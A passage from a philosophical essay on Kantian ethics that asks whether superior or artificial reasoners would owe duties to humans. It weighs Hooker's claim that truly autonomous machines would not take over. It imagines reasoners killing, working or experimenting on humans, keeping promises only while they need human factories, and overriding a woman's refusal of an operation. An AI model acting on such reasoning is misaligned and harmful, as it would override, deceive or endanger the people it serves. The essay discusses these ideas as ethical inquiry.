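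Douglas's addition would be little comfort to the people who lost their protection. On the main question, Kant is clearly on Buchanan's side, and McMahan's argument is much stronger against someone who thinks moral status rises gradually with intelligence. A Kantian doesn't think a clever person has more dignity than a stupid one, so he has no reason to expect a cleverer species to have more dignity than ours. But McMahan could ask why there should be exactly one threshold, and why we should happen to have passed it. Kant would have to answer that a being needs only access to the moral law to place someone under an obligation.

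### A reasoner that denies we can bind it

A superior reasoner might know that humans are persons and still refuse to let their wishes limit what it does. This would be wrong, but it is no objection to Kant, since a slaveholder who ignores what his slaves want still owes them their freedom. If the reasoner believed that it should treat humans decently only for the sake of its own character, it would be committing the amphiboly in reverse, mistaking a duty to others for a duty to itself.

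A superior reasoner might also honestly fail to see any reason in us, and Kant's own principles would give it some excuse. It could say about our cathedrals what Kant said about the beaver's dam, that instinct might have produced them. Müller points out that Kant would therefore reject Palatnik's idea that we recognize other reasoners by the patterns in what they do. Humans instead infer from their own case that other humans reason. The superior reasoner would also start from its own case, but it would find us much less similar to itself than we find each other.

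A superior reasoner that could predict whatever we do from the state of our brains might conclude that our talk about reasons is idle. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) gives a good answer, though it is about how humans regard machines. Hooker says that an agent is a being whose behaviour can be explained both by its causes and by the reasons it can give. In his example, a household robot hasn't washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are rusting and that a mechanic told it to stay away from water. Even if the owner knows the robot's program well enough to predict everything it does, he can reasonably regard it as an agent if it can regularly answer in this way. By the same argument, a reasoner that could predict everything a woman does would still have grounds to regard her as an agent if she could tell it why she did it.

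The reasoner may not have to regard her as an agent. Hooker notes that people have refused to see humans of other races and religions as moral agents, and he cites Alan Gewirth's long argument that this is irrational. But he isn't certain that Gewirth's argument works beyond human agents. He claims only that someone who chooses to deal with machines as agents is committed to regarding them as agents. A superior reasoner would make that commitment if it bargained with us or asked us for our reasons, but not if it studied us without communicating, and Hooker's argument gives it no reason to communicate.

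Some later Kantian views would make our position weaker. If the moral law arises from people holding one another to account, as Stephen Darwall thinks, it isn't clear how it could bind a reasoner that had never taken part in that practice with humans.

Müller would agree with a superior reasoner that our wills can't bind it, but under his own theory it would still owe us duties because we can be happy or unhappy. It could not escape these duties by classing us with dogs, since it would owe duties to dogs too.

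This is an advantage of Müller's theory, but the theory also gives less authority to a person's refusal. Suppose a woman refuses an operation, and the reasoner knows that she would be glad afterwards if it operated anyway. If her will can bind the reasoner, her refusal settles the matter. On Müller's account her refusal has no such authority, and a reasoner that understood her much better than she understands herself might see little reason to respect it. Müller can appeal to Kant's remark that other people may judge for themselves what belongs to their happiness (6:388), but he would then have to explain why a being with much better judgment should always defer to hers. People who expect to live among superior reasoners have more reason than others to want their refusals to be binding.

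### Reason without the moral law

Kant allowed for a being that reasons extremely well and recognizes no moral law. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, he distinguishes the predisposition to "humanity" from the predisposition to "personality". "Humanity" has a narrower sense here than in the *Groundwork* and covers the use of reason to serve incentives other than the moral law, for example when people compare themselves with others to decide whether they are happy. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive in itself, and it depends on a kind of reason that commands unconditionally.

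In a note at 6:26, Kant explains why he doesn't treat personality as part of humanity. Even the most rational being in the world might act only on incentives that come from the things it wants. It could reason carefully about how to get as much of what it wants as possible without ever suspecting that a moral law exists. Kant adds that if the law were not already present in us, no amount of clever reasoning would lead us to it.

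This possibility fits Kant's later view very well, but the *Groundwork* less well. There he argues that every rational being with a will must think of itself as free (4:447–448), and he connects freedom with the moral law so closely that a rational will without the law seems impossible. In the note, he no longer treats having reason as enough for the law to bind a being. His claim that the moral law binds all rational beings therefore holds only if "rational" includes the capacity to act on that law.

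A reasoner without the moral law would not owe humans even indirect duties, because it would have no duties to itself from which they could follow. It would have no duties to its peers either. If it killed someone, the harm would be terrible, but on Kant's theory it would not wrong its victim any more than a flood would. We would also owe it nothing, however intelligent it was. Timmermann considers imaginary animals that have only theoretical reason and watch their own actions and mental states like spectators. He agrees that they would not be equal members of the moral community, but he asks whether we could treat them as mere means, and he thinks the case might have changed Kant's mind.

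We could not easily tell such a reasoner from one that respected us. Kant says that a person of good morals and a morally good person may behave exactly the same way, although only the second always acts because the law requires it. When people do the right thing from ambition, self-love, or even sympathy, their motive agrees with the law only by accident, and on another occasion it could lead them to break the law. A reasoner that kept its promises to us because it needed our factories would lose that reason once it had built its own.

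### Would a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

Hooker thinks that a machine with enough reason of the right kind could not be like this. His argument owes a good deal to Kant, though he avoids Kant's vocabulary:

1. An autonomous being acts for reasons that it could give.
2. If a reason justifies an action for one agent, it justifies the action for every agent to whom the reason applies.
3. So an agent's reasons must be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting in the same way.
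4. Unethical behaviour fails this test. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose.
5. Reasons that contradict themselves can't explain behaviour, so unethical behaviour is not really action.
6. A truly autonomous machine is therefore an ethical one.

He applies this to superintelligent machines. A machine that overrode a human's ethical plans would have to accept that someone with the same reasons could override its own, which he regards as a contradiction. He concludes that autonomous machines would not "take over" and oppress humans, even if humans were less intelligent. They also would not reprogram themselves to avoid ethics, because that would be unethical.

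The fifth step is the weakest. A con man who lies for money relies on most people being honest, so his plan would fail if everyone adopted it, but the plan still explains what he does. Hooker says that an agent's reasons need not be good or convincing, and it is hard to see why they must be universally consistent to explain what the agent does. If we accept the step anyway, the conclusion becomes much less reassuring, because a machine that enslaved people would not count as autonomous but would harm them just as much.

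The argument about overriding other agents' plans also has a gap. A superior reasoner might hold that any being may use beings whose reasoning is far below its own. No human could use that reason against it. It would have to accept that a still higher being could use it in turn, but it might be willing to do so, or be confident that no such being exists. Hooker requires only that the victim could *conceivably* have the same reasons. A reasoner that took this requirement seriously would have to imagine itself in the lower position, and Kant would say that no rational being can consent to being a mere means. Kant's claim is plausible, but it relies on the idea that persons are ends in themselves, which goes beyond consistency.

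Hooker also lets agents use force to stop unethical behaviour, because he holds that such behaviour isn't an exercise of autonomy. In his example, the owner of a cleaning robot that wrecks the furniture may install a fix. A machine could apply the same rule to us. If it were much better than we are at finding contradictions in people's reasons, it might find that much of human life had no protection from its interference. Hooker's condition that the force must prevent nothing except the unethical behaviour would limit this interference, since it generally rules out locking people up. But a machine that could stop people each time they were about to lie could meet that condition and still leave them very little room to run their own lives.

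Hooker holds that agency requires no emotions, so the machine he describes could owe duties to us, and fulfil them, without feeling anything for us. This would be a large advantage over a reasoner that saw us as Kant saw dogs, as beings to whom it owed no duties directly.

### Humans in the animals' place

Suppose a group of superior reasoners settles on Earth. They recognize a moral law and have duties to one another, but have decided, wrongly in Kant's view, that humans are things. What would Kant's duties regarding animals require of them in their treatment of humans?

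Kant's argument would give superior reasoners indirect duties regarding humans only if they needed something like sympathy to deal with one another. Kant calls sympathy a natural predisposition, and nothing in his account of reason implies that every rational being has it. A single capacity for sympathy would also have to cover both their peers and humans. Most humans probably can't separate their sympathy for animals from their sympathy for people, but a reasoner with better control of its own mind might easily separate its sympathy for humans from its sympathy for its peers. An artificial reasoner might even save a copy of its character before doing something cruel and restore the copy afterwards. Nozick's question about why killing animals should brutalize anyone would then have no good answer.

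Much would also depend on whether we resembled them as dogs resemble us. If the reasoners expressed pain by changing colour, they would know that a human scream meant pain, but they might feel no more sympathy than we feel for a creaking door. Reasoners that had learned to think from human books might sympathise with us much more readily.

A reasoner with no peers would be in the same position as the last man on Earth with his dog, and would have no clear duty to preserve its own sympathy.

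Suppose, though, that the reasoners have peers, feel sympathy for us, and would lose that sympathy by being cruel. Kant's rulings on animals would then apply to us as follows.

Superior reasoners who owed us only indirect duties could kill us, as long as they did it quickly and without pain. If they wanted the land under a town, they could release an odourless gas at night. Humans dread death when they see it coming, but the reasoners could prevent that dread by keeping the plan secret. Grief could even give them a reason to kill more people. If they killed one man, they would have to ignore his widow's misery, but if they killed his whole family and all his friends, there might be no one left to grieve. The rule is tolerable for chickens partly because chickens, unlike humans, don't make plans for next year.

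Under Kant's rule for animals, superior reasoners could make us work, but not beyond our strength. In 1755, Kant supposed that the inhabitants of Jupiter could do at least as much in five hours of daylight as we do in twelve. An overseer from Jupiter who judged us by his own standard would soon exhaust us, which the rule would forbid. But the rule does not require wages or consent. It would allow owners to make a man spend forty years sorting minerals that meant nothing to him, as long as he had enough food and rest. A sympathetic owner might notice that he was miserable and feel some pressure to improve his life, but would have no reason to free him if he seemed content.

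They could also experiment on us for a good purpose if they had no other method. For example, they could infect people with a painful disease to find a cure for their own young. This rule might protect us better than it protects dogs, because beings so much cleverer than our scientists would find another method more often. But when they couldn't find one, the rule wouldn't limit how many people they used.

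Finally, the reasoners would have to be grateful for long service. A woman who had interpreted for them for decades could expect a comfortable old age. Someone who had never worked for them could expect nothing from their gratitude, just as we owe none to a wild deer. If the reasoners could do everything for themselves, no human could earn gratitude through service. Humans might still have a claim on it if they had built the reasoners. Kant says that gratitude extends to our predecessors, even those we can't name (6:455), so artificial reasoners could regard all of humanity rather as the master regards his old dog. But they would look after us to preserve their own disposition to gratitude, and Kant's rule about killing would still apply.

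Most of these duties depend on the reasoners feeling sympathy for us, so the model would protect us least from reasoners that feel none, which are the ones we would have most reason to fear. A reasoner that had never felt sympathy, and treated its peers well only out of respect for the moral law, could torture people without weakening any disposition it needed. It would have no duty to kill us painlessly or to let us rest, and it could experiment on us out of idle curiosity. It would still have a duty of gratitude only if it had a separate feeling of gratitude to preserve.

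A few restraints don't depend on sympathy. One reasoner might promise another not to damage a particular human, as someone might promise to look after a neighbour's tomatoes. If the reasoners also loved beautiful things apart from any use, they would have a reason not to destroy humans wantonly, similar to Kant's reason for sparing crystals. This would protect people they found beautiful more than others, and it would still allow them to destroy anyone who was in the way of something useful.

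The duty not to lie to oneself could protect us much better. Kant thinks this is a duty to oneself, and a being needs no sympathy to have it. Suppose a woman tells the reasoners that they promised to let her go, that they expect one another to keep promises, and that they would object if anyone broke a promise to them. A dog can't make this argument. If they saw that her argument was good and still classed her as a thing because she was useful, they would be deceiving themselves. They could fulfill their duty to themselves only by admitting that she is a person, and then they would owe it to her to let her go.
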